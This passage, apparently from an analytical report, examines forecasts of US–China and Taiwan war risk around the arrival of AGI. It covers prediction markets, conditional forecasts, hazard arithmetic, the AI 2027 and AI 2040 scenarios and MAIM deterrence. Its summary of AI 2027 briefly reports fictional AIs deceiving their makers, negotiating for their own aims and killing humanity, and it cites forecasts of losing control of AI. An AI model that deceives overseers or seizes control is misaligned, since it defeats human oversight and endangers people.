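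Adding the results of Models A and B would bring back the problem of overlapping pathways. A clash between China and the Philippines could draw in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines, and worsen US–China relations elsewhere. The spread of AI weapons also affects the risks in both models. Kempkey and colleagues treat the pathways separately, and acknowledge that this understates the total where pathways reinforce each other and overstates it where they share a cause. Neither model covers a direct attack by one great power on another's AGI programme.

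### Asking forecasters for the difference

For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters on Metaculus answered questions about AI in nuclear command systems, tension between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons. Separate forecasts of such trends don't show how much forecasters think one affects another. Analysts can estimate this with paired conditional questions, in which forecasters give the probability of war if something happens and the probability if it doesn't.

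One such pair, by the Metaculus user will_aldred, shows how easily people could misread the answers. The condition was about an American sea-launched cruise missile by 2030. Forecasters gave a 10% chance of a US–China war before 2035 if the condition was met and 4% if it wasn't. Only six people answered, so one or two of them changing their minds could have moved either number considerably. That makes the gap weak evidence that the missile more than doubles the risk. The condition was later met, and Metaculus annulled the other half of the pair, so neither the 4% nor the six-point difference can ever be scored.

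Even a perfect forecast of the chance of war with and without the missile would not show that the missile causes war. Suppose relations are equally likely to be tense or calm, and the chance of war by 2035 is 12% if they are tense and 2% if they are calm. Suppose also that the United States acquires the missile in 80% of the tense cases and 20% of the calm ones, and that the missile has no effect on the chance of war. The chance of war is still 10% with the missile and 4% without it, because the United States acquires it more often when relations are tense.

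Readers can also make the opposite mistake, of seeing no effect where there is one. The other pair by will_aldred, about an American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, drew almost identical answers. Forecasters may have thought the promise would make no difference, or they may have thought it would deter China but that a president would make it only when war already looked more likely.

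Metaculus gives an 8% chance of a world war by five years after AGI, but has no matching forecast for a world without AGI. A pair of forecasts with and without AGI would have the problems above and a worse one, because war can delay AGI. Suppose one pair gave the chance of a US–China war before 2035, depending on whether AGI arrives before 2030. Assume there is a 10% chance of war before 2030, and that such a war would destroy enough chip production to rule out AGI by then. Without a war, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. From 2030 to 2035, the chance of war is 12% if AGI has arrived and 8% if it hasn't.

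In this example, AGI raises the later risk by half. Yet the correct answers to the paired question are 12% with AGI and 22% without it, because all the early wars are counted in the case without AGI. A reader would wrongly conclude from these answers that AGI nearly halves the risk of war.

The question writer could avoid this by counting only wars that begin after 2030 and voiding both halves if a war starts earlier. The answers would then be the correct 12% and 8%. Hidden common causes would still be a problem, since a bitter rivalry could both speed up AGI and make war more likely. Using a condition that diplomacy hardly affects, such as whether a particular training method keeps working as developers add computing power, would reduce that problem, but it would measure something narrower than the effect of AGI.

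## How likely is war before AGI arrives, or soon after?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States and China may go to war before either has AGI, for reasons that have nothing to do with it. China is building barges for landing troops on beaches, practising with civilian ferries and holding exercises around Taiwan that could turn into a blockade. Xi is in his seventies and would probably like to take the island in his lifetime. Slowing growth and an ageing population may also persuade him that the next few years are his best chance.

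When the essay appeared, traders on Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. Together these imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier. The essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% a bit high and had bet against it.

The author complains that AI forecasters leave such a war out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for advanced AI that it calls "all-things-considered" but does not mention a conflict. In one scenario cited in the essay, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI programme. The author accepts that forecasters may leave outside shocks out of a model, but wants them to say so and to estimate how likely the shocks are.

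The omission matters because a war over Taiwan would cut off most of the chips used for AI. The essay cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. One reader expected a smaller slowdown because TSMC's factory in Arizona is already running.

The argument is weaker if AGI is close. The author concedes that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give it less weight, and many forecasters have since moved towards that timeline.

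### A race between two events

If war and AGI each have a constant annual hazard, the chance that war comes first is

P(war first) = h(war) / (h(war) + h(AGI))

In any short interval before either event has happened, the chance of war is proportional to h(war) and the chance of AGI is proportional to h(AGI). So whenever the first event comes, the chance that it is a war is h(war) / (h(war) + h(AGI)).

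If AGI has an even chance of arriving within M years, its annual hazard is ln(2)/M, so a four-year median gives 17.3% a year. Metaculus forecasters implied a hazard of 1.8% a year for a US–China war. The chance that war comes before AGI is then 1.8/(1.8 + 17.3), or about 9%. With a ten-year median, the AGI hazard is 6.9% a year and the chance that war comes first is 21%.

In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2030 for the first publicly announced general AI system. The median had been August 2033 in August 2025. The table compares these dates with two others that appeared earlier. For Lifland and colleagues, it uses the midpoint of their range, an even chance before 2028. The last column uses Metaculus's 5% annual hazard for a full-scale invasion of Taiwan, whether or not the United States fights.

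| AGI forecast | Median wait | US–China war comes first | Invasion of Taiwan comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 1 year | 3% | 7% |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | 4 years | 9% | 22% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 8 years | 17% | 37% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 24 years | 38% | 63% |

Based on Metaculus's forecast dates for AGI, the chance of a US–China war before AGI has almost halved, from 17% to 9%. If the median date had stayed at August 2033, the chance would have fallen only to about 15% as time passed. Most of the fall therefore comes from forecasters expecting AGI sooner and doesn't imply that they have become less worried about war.

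The gap between 9% and 38% partly reflects different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median of 2050 also leaves out their 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the median to about 2057 and raises the chance that war comes first to 44%. That calculation is very rough because it applies a war forecast for the years before 2035 to several later decades.

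A constant hazard also describes AGI forecasts poorly, because many of them have a long tail of late dates. The middle half of the Metaculus distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2.5, 6 or 20 years, which roughly fits that spread, the chance of a US–China war before AGI is 12% instead of 9%. Almost two-thirds of that chance comes from the 20-year case. So for someone who expects AGI by 2030 but isn't sure, the late dates matter more to the estimate than the median does.

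The chance that war comes before AGI depends on two other assumptions. If AGI forecasters have already allowed for a war that delays AGI, the hazard of AGI in a peaceful world is higher than the one used here, and the chance that war comes first is lower. But if AI makes war more likely as AGI approaches, the chance is higher. Doubling the war hazard for the last two years before AGI would raise it from 9% to about 12%.

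The same arithmetic can split the probability in a fixed-deadline forecast between war before AGI and war after it. At 1.8% a year, the chance of a US–China war between now and 2035 is about 13%. If the median estimate for AGI is four years away, about 7 of those percentage points fall before AGI and 6 after it. If the median is ten years away, the split is 10 and 3. These figures assume that AGI does not change the annual risk of war.

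A war that starts before AGI could also become a war about AI. The Taiwan essay suggests that leaders might realise the importance of AGI during the fighting, and then attack chip factories and data centres, start secret crash programmes or assassinate researchers. A forecaster would record this as a war that began before AGI and from other causes, although AI might be the reason for much of the damage.

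### A model that gives war its own term

One AGI forecast did include war. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. One of these was a 70% chance that war would not derail AGI.

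The 70% came from two judgements. They thought that if the world was on course for AGI, there was a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and that if such a war happened, there was a 75% chance it would push AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it.

The 40% covers more than great-power war, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that no other country resists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted this case because they expected sanctions and the loss of foreign supplies to stop TSMC's factories even without a wider war. They thought most of the risk came from Taiwan, and separately put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers at 10%.

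They reached 40% by starting from other people's forecasts, which they read as a 36–71% chance that China would attack Taiwan and a 20–45% chance of global war. Because they had lived through decades of relative peace, they leaned towards lower figures, about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for global war. They then raised the total because AGI would give rivals a reason to attack. For example, a Russian leader who saw the United States close to AGI might expect to lose export markets and military standing within a few years, and to have only a short time to act.

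They describe this adjustment as substantial, but it was fairly small. The starting figure was 30% if every global war in their estimate began over Taiwan, or 37% if the two risks were independent. Raising it to 40% implies that AI multiplies the annual hazard by between 1.1 and 1.4. Few published estimates allow even this rough a calculation of how much a forecaster thinks AGI adds to the risk of war.

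The evidence for the starting figures is uneven. The 36% comes from extending a forecast by six superforecasters, who gave a 14% chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. The 71% comes from polls in which 6% to 11% of international relations scholars expected China to use force within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated those shares of people as a yearly probability of about 8% and extended it over 15 years, so the top of their range deserves little weight.

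Multiplying the war term by the others raises a second problem, because the ten obstacles share causes. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression and limit chip production, and the model has separate terms for both. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each term assumes success at the earlier steps, and they invite readers who think two obstacles always occur together to set one of them to 100%. They also acknowledge that such chains can mislead, citing Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which came from multiplying together a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles.

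The war term can only lower the estimated chance of AGI. But war might also raise that chance if a government spent heavily on AI and overrode regulators' objections, as the Taiwan essay's mention of secret crash programmes suggests. Disrupted chip supplies would probably outweigh this for several years, but a full model would include both effects.

The risk that war derails AGI also depends heavily on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed it would come near the end of their 20-year period, if at all, and advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower the estimated risk substantially. Their 40% chance of severe war over 20 years works out at about 2.6% a year, or 10% over four years. With their 75% chance that such a war would derail AGI, the risk of derailment is 7% over four years, compared with 30% over 20. When they repeated the exercise for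 2100, they raised the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90%, because AI developers would have decades to recover.

War contributed little to the model's very low total, which would rise only from 0.4% to 0.6% without the war term. The lowest of the ten probabilities was a 16% chance that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour. Someone who rejects the 0.4% because of AI progress over the past three years could still accept the estimate for war.

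### World war within five years of AGI

In July 2024, Metaculus wrote a set of questions about the world five years after AGI. The median probability forecasters gave to a world war by that point fell from 10% to 8% in the year after autumn 2024, while the number of forecasters apparently rose from 36 to 60.

The question counts world wars before AGI as well as in the five years after it. In autumn 2025, forecasters expected AGI in 2033, so the question covered about 13 years, and the 8% forecast amounted to about 0.65% a year. That is a little over a third of the annual risk that Metaculus forecasters gave for a US–China war, which is plausible because the question counts only wars that kill at least 10 million people. If the risk were the same every year, about 3 of the 8 percentage points would fall in the five years after AGI.

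The 8% forecast from people thinking specifically about AGI gives no sign that AGI makes world war more likely. In May 2023, Metaculus put the chance of a world war by 2050 at 23%, or about 1% a year, according to forecasts collected by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. At that rate, the chance over 13 years would be 12%, which is higher than 8%. But the two forecasts were made more than two years apart and probably come from different people, so the difference isn't evidence that AGI would reduce the risk either.

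According to the announcement *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the questions assume that humans are not extinct. This hardly matters by the estimate of 168 Metaculus forecasters, who put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. But the announcement's author put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 60%. For someone that pessimistic, the assumption could exclude many of the worst outcomes, including any war that left no survivors.

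These forecasts come from small groups. In December 2024 the Metaculus question on world war had 37 forecasters, and the middle half of their answers ran from 3% to 20%. Even if they had been a random sample of some larger group, that group's median could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 15%, so chance alone could explain the fall from 10% to 8%. Some answers were also much higher than the median, and these had pulled the average up to 13.5% in the autumn of 2024.

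But they weren't a random sample. Anyone can answer, so the sample consists of people interested enough in life after AGI to do so. A specialist on the Chinese military who thinks AGI is a fantasy will probably skip the question, while someone who reads about AI risk every day may answer the whole set. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of AGI on the same site, so only a small minority of those interested in AGI also forecast whether a world war would accompany it. Other questions in the set have even fewer answers, such as 14 for deaths from infectious disease.

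Forecasters also won't learn whether they were right until five years after AGI, so they get no practice at this kind of question. The announcement advised readers to defer to the crowd on short-range geopolitics, but to look at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to their forecasts on certain long-range questions.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The same set includes a more worrying forecast. In October 2025, 34 people who answered *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold.

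The 30% forecast for a failure of deterrence is nearly four times the forecast for a world war. If both groups represented the same population of forecasters, at least 22 of those 30 percentage points would involve no world war, even if every expected world war happened where deterrence had failed. One side might gain the ability to destroy the other's missiles and never use it, the weaker side might give way, or the two might fight a smaller war.

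The forecast concerns a scenario in which AI lets a country disarm a nuclear rival, which Rendall and colleagues fear and Fearon thinks unlikely. But 34 self-selected forecasters can't settle that disagreement, and the difference between 30% and 8% may only mean that people didn't check whether their answers to separate questions were consistent.

Another question in the set, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), had a 6% forecast from 59 people in November 2025. A company with its own forces could fight a large war that datasets of wars between states would not include.

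### Forecasts that name AI as the cause

The world war forecasts cover wars whether or not AI causes them. Manifold traders give a 59% chance that one state will attack or threaten another specifically over AI before 2030.

The conditions for this question are much easier to meet than they sound. A conditional threat, such as "do X or we will attack", counts if it comes from a head of state, a senior minister or a military leader. The "advances" need not be real, and buying large numbers of chips or intending to improve one's AI is enough. A single sentence from a defence minister could therefore settle the question without any troops moving. Governments make far more threats than they carry out, so the 59% estimate is compatible with almost no chance of a war over AI.

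Hardly anyone has bet in the Manifold market. It showed only 640 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold was offering new users, so one person with a strong opinion could have set the price.

For their work on AI and nuclear risk, the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus put questions to a more carefully chosen group in September 2022. The group was made up of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects from the most accurate 2% of its users. All the forecasts ran to 2028.

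| Event before 2028 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The US puts a neural network into nuclear command systems, and this becomes public by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same, and this becomes public by 2038 | 15% |
| US and Chinese forces have an air or sea incident with military casualties | 19% |
| Chinese troops fight in foreign or contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| China abandons its promise not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |

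The first two figures, 20% and 15%, may be well below the chance that AI enters nuclear command at all, because they count only use that becomes public. The forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to use neural networks in this way, but also more likely to keep it secret. One forecaster gave a 60% chance of American use and a 35% chance that such use would become public, which gives a 21% chance of publicly known use. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, which gives about 10%.

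The 19% estimate for an incident between American and Chinese forces is equivalent to 4% a year, a little over twice Metaculus's later annual probability of a US–China war. The forecasters noted that greater use of drones makes a qualifying incident less likely, because shooting down a drone kills nobody.

These forecasters were better qualified than the volunteers who answered the questions about life after AGI, but they weren't forecasting war or AI's effect on it.

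The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to comparing futures with more and less AI. In May and June, the institute asked experts and superforecasters about catastrophes under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

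The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, die within five years. That is about 80 times Metaculus's minimum death toll for a world war, so most great-power wars would fall far short of it. The fivefold increase also covers every way AI might kill people, including accidents and engineered diseases, so it can't be used as a multiplier for the probability of war.

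The panel's longer-range answers allow a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays no part, including an ordinary nuclear war. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI, which leaves about 5%. With slow progress, the median for an AI-related catastrophe was 2%, roughly 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5%. Medians from different questions don't subtract exactly, but the experts apparently didn't expect rapid AI progress to do much to prevent catastrophes unrelated to AI.

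The institute also asked about much smaller events, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. A single misdirected strike in a war between small states could qualify. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

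## What war risk do AGI scenarios and strategy papers imply?

The most influential scenarios and strategy papers about AGI discuss war at length but rarely give it a probability. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw "a real chance" that the last stage of the race to AGI would coincide with a world war. He expected AGI in about 2027, the year many Taiwan watchers had named for a possible Chinese invasion.

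"A real chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and the difference matters for the essay's advice that the United States should race to keep a clear lead over China, because racing might itself provoke an attack. Suppose an American slowdown gave China a 20% chance of dominating the world, racing would remove this danger, and Chinese domination would be as bad as a war. Racing would then be the better choice only if it added less than 20 percentage points to the risk of war. Aschenbrenner's wording is too vague to tell whether it would.

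### A war that never quite starts

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by a few months, mainly because China has only 10–12% of the world's computing power for AI. Taiwan still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, so Chinese officials repeatedly consider attacking it.

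| Date in the story | State of the race | Moves towards war |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China is about six months behind | Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan |
| February 2027 | China steals an American model | The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | China is two months behind and expects the gap to grow | Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and the White House asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres |

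At first China holds back from attacking Taiwan because its spies think they can steal an American model, a less drastic option, and they succeed. By August 2027 China has little chance of stealing another, because the United States has tightened security and caught the last Chinese spy. American diplomats also ignore Chinese overtures about arms control. China now has a stronger motive for attacking Taiwan than a year earlier, yet the story gives no reason why the hawks lose the argument.

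The story then splits on whether OpenBrain keeps using a model that seems to be deceiving its makers. In the "race" ending, which a forecaster would have to score as "no US–China war", OpenBrain keeps using it. The United States turns down large Chinese concessions for a pause, and both countries build enormous robot arsenals. In 2029 the two sides' AIs negotiate a peace that serves the AIs' own aims, and the successor they design together kills humanity in 2030.

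In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops to fix its model and loses its lead. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. An American AI warns the president that racing ahead could start a war, possibly a nuclear one. The president races anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that the two sides could probably reach a deal before anyone used nuclear weapons. The two countries avoid war because their AIs agree on a treaty in July 2028.

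Both endings therefore avoid war through bargaining between superintelligences, which nobody has observed. In their summary of the scenario's lessons, the authors write that the race will end in war, a deal or the effective surrender of one side, but they don't say how likely each is.

### How likely is the story itself?

A scenario can be a forecast that its authors believe, one path picked from many, or a warning meant to prevent the events it describes. Readers need to know which kind it is before they infer a war probability from it.

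Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario a best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but even the best guess about a long chain of events is usually unlikely to be right in full. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

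The last term can't exceed 1, so adding a step can never make a story more likely. A story also can't be more likely than its least likely step. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research, a process that begins in mid-2026 in the story. If they were right, the full story had at most a 9% chance. The same traders gave between 28% and 70% to four other predictions from it. If all five were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 0.6%. The true figure was probably higher, because faster AI progress would make several of them more likely.

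But the chance of war could still be high. If a scenario without a war has an 11% chance, the other 89% is spread across scenarios nobody has written down, and any share of those might include a war. China could invade Taiwan without nationalising any laboratories, for example. A forecaster estimating the risk of war has to add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that include one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also call their scenario one of many possible futures. They wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The two endings therefore don't imply a 50% chance of each. The story was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played the parts of governments and companies. Counting how many of these ended in war would come closer to sampling the possible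 paths, but players may escalate more readily than real leaders because their lives aren't at risk.

The dates are uncertain too. In a note added to *AI 2027*, the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median date for an AI that can do all the work of a top programmer by a year and a half.

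At Metaculus's annual hazard of 5% for an invasion of Taiwan, those extra 18 months carry about a 7% chance of one.

Reading the scenario as a warning makes it hard to check afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's readers include the US vice president, JD Vance. If Washington and Beijing avoided an arms race partly because officials had read it, the lack of a race would not show that the scenario was wrong. But anyone whose prediction fails could use the same excuse. A warning is easier to judge if its author estimates the probability of disaster without action and how much each proposed action would reduce it.

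Forecasters can estimate the probability of some parts of the scenario. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions, 16 of which are listed on the site, about AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors gave input on the questions. Multiplying the forecasts would not give the probability of the whole scenario, because each forecast covers an event on its own rather than the event given the earlier steps. If two events each have a 50% chance but always happen together, the chance of both is 50%, while multiplying gives 25%.

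### The wars that the story leaves out

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China faces the same chip shortage but invades Taiwan in late 2026, because its older and smuggled chips aren't enough to keep up with OpenBrain. China had not invaded by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence against the scenario's reasoning, since even a serious risk of war usually produces no war in a given year. Invasion is a believable response to the shortage, but so is the espionage in the other scenario, so much depends on the writer's judgement at this single step.

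If Chinese leaders accepted the assumptions of *AI 2027*, they would have a strong case for blockading Taiwan early. In the scenario, the balance of power depends on who has superintelligence, and access to chips largely determines who gets it first. Cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips before the American lead grew would be the quickest way to close the gap.

It might not work, though. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also relies on foreign chips. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling them to China and crack down on smuggling, while still getting chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona and from the American company Intel. The effect on the race would depend on how quickly each country could expand its own production. If Taiwan's factories survived, they might also become leverage in peace talks.

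A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf for the war with Iran, and Beijing might see this as an opportunity.

Such a war would especially undermine the slowdown ending. In that ending, OpenBrain can stop and fix its model because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If the United States had lost most of its supply of new chips, stopping would look much more dangerous to the White House. The war would also cut trade between China, the world's largest manufacturer, and the United States, one of its biggest customers, and attacks on power grids could delay AI in both countries.

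In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo listed "World War III" as one of five big problems that superintelligence would cause. He ranked it below losing control of AI and the concentration of power in a few companies, but above unemployment and misuse by terrorists. He has in mind a war over the sudden shift in power that superintelligence would bring, not a war over Taiwan that starts for other reasons and interrupts the AI race.

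### What the papers on deterrence need to be true

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

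The argument depends on a high risk of attack but doesn't include an estimate of it. The threat works only if a government planning a monopoly thinks its rivals would probably act. If the government would gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage, it should give up only if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above 50%. If it would gain twice as much as it would lose, the threshold rises to about 67%.

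But these are probabilities of sabotage *if* someone tries for a monopoly. The overall risk of war from this cause could be small:

P(war) = P(attempt) × P(sabotage given an attempt) × P(war given sabotage)

The numbers in this example are invented. If the threat of sabotage keeps the chance of an attempt at 10%, rivals respond to an attempt with sabotage 70% of the time, and sabotage leads to war 10% of the time, the risk of war is 0.7%. If leaders don't believe the threat and the chance of an attempt is 50%, the risk is 3.5%.

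The last term creates a difficulty for the strategy, because governments will hesitate to sabotage a rival if they think doing so would start a war, and the rival knows this. The strategy therefore works best when sabotage is very likely to follow an attempt but unlikely to lead to war. Cyberattacks meet these conditions better than missiles, but they may also be easier to withstand. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks fail because DeepCent has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks.

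The RAND collection edited by Jim Mitre and others doesn't support a single estimate of war risk because its contributors disagree too much. The editors didn't ask them to use the same definition of AGI or of stability, and the introduction gives no probability of war. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AGI helping small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

Karl Mueller's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains that such technical arguments may not settle the matter because leaders act on what they believe AGI can do. A mistaken belief can therefore start a war. Suppose a leader thinks that losing the country's nuclear deterrent would be twice as bad as fighting now. Attacking makes sense to that leader once the chance of losing the deterrent seems higher than 50%. If the true chance is 10% but advisers say 60%, the leader attacks even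 though the true chance doesn't justify it.

Mueller describes several ways to prevent this. A country can harden or hide its AGI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by sharing information and technology. The threat to retaliate is weakest against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The same problem makes the threat of sabotage in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy more believable, because a rival that expects to act in secret has less to fear from retaliation.

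### A plan that depends on peace

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by the same team as the earlier scenario. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the team's call for a "verified slowdown", meaning that each country could check what the other was doing. The podcast Lawfare describes the team's method as "scenario scrutiny", which tests a policy by working out in detail how it might go. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the lack of a great-power war in it is not a forecast of peace.

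According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Neither number is a probability of war. The first estimate leaves 80–95% for all other futures, including other deals, an AI takeover and war. If one in ten of those futures included a great-power war, that would add 8 to 9.5 percentage points to the risk. If one in three did, it would add 27 to 32 points.

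The AI education company SmarterX describes one of the alternatives, Plan B, as fighting China with a coalition led by the United States. In that scenario, cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the US president has to choose between war and letting superhuman AIs take over.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China might accept a deal because it shares many American worries about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The deal could collapse if each side hid about 1.5% of its chips and used them to build a dangerous AI, although *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would take more than a decade. Uneven growth could also endanger the deal. If the two economies started out equal, and AI made America's grow by 150% a year and China's by only 100%, America's would be nine times as large after ten years and could support a far stronger military.

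The plan also tries to make war less likely if the deal collapses. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China would build its own in Canada, so each side could destroy the other's new computing power without bombing the other's territory. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM. Lowering the chance that sabotage leads to war would also make the threat of sabotage more believable.

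For Kokotajlo, the case for Plan A doesn't depend on the risk of war. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, a probability much higher than 15%. By those numbers, the deal would be worth making even if it raised the risk of an equally terrible war by 30 percentage points.

If superintelligence would end the risk of war once it arrived, and the ordinary annual risk of a US–China war is the 1.8% implied by Metaculus, the chance of such a war before superintelligence is 7% if it arrives at the end of 2030 and 22% if it arrives at the end of 2040. A deal to delay it from 2030 to 2040 would therefore reduce the total risk of war only if the race raised the annual risk to more than 3.5 times its ordinary level, or if the deal cut the annual risk by more than 70%.

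But if superintelligence left the risk of war unchanged, delaying it would not increase that risk. Alexander accepts that a delay would give nuclear war and other dangers more time to occur, and would therefore delay superintelligence for decades at most.

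## How accurate have forecasts of war been?

Forecasters have done fairly well on wars that were already under way or visibly close, but poorly at predicting when new ones would start. They have almost no record on direct war between great powers, because the last one ended in 1953. Most evidence about their accuracy comes from forecasts of smaller wars, over shorter horizons, than those that matter for the transition to AGI.

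### Good scores are cheap when wars are rare

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an invasion an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

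Suppose that 100 pairs of rival states could fight next year, and that one pair does.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% for every pair | 0.0099 |
| 20% for five pairs, including the one that fights, and 0% for the rest | 0.0080 |
| 40% for the same five pairs and 0% for the rest | 0.0100 |

A forecaster who gives every pair a 1% chance of war is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score, but provides no warning. A forecaster who singles out the right five pairs is far more useful to a government, yet scores only 0.0019 better. One who is somewhat too alarmed about those five scores slightly worse than the forecaster who gives every pair 1%. A low Brier score on war therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from quoting the base rate.

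### Experts, tournaments and statistical models

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent the next two decades testing such experts' forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 experts who had answered about 27,000 questions, most with three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something. As a group, they did worse than if they had given each outcome an equal chance. About 15% of the events they considered impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain didn't.

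According to a later essay in Cato Unbound, nobody knew how much forecasts could be improved. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, funded a large test between 2011 and 2015 in which five university teams forecast the answers to roughly 500 questions about world affairs. Most of the questions closed within a year. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the top 2% as superforecasters and combined their answers. The team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

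These results show that skill in geopolitical forecasting exists and persists over time. But the questions were deliberately short-range, and in Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A forecast of war before 2035 covers nearly twice that period.

Statistical models have a similar weakness. ViEWS, a system developed at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, issues monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Recent fighting is the best predictor of more fighting, so such systems are good at predicting where violence will continue but have more trouble with places that have been at peace. When Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) tested a leading academic model of civil war, its estimated probability didn't exceed 50%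 for any of the 107 wars in its own data. Few countries at peace have a 50% chance of civil war in any given year, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but it shows how low the estimates can be just before a war. A model of war between great powers would have even less data to learn from.

### Ukraine, Kashmir and Iran

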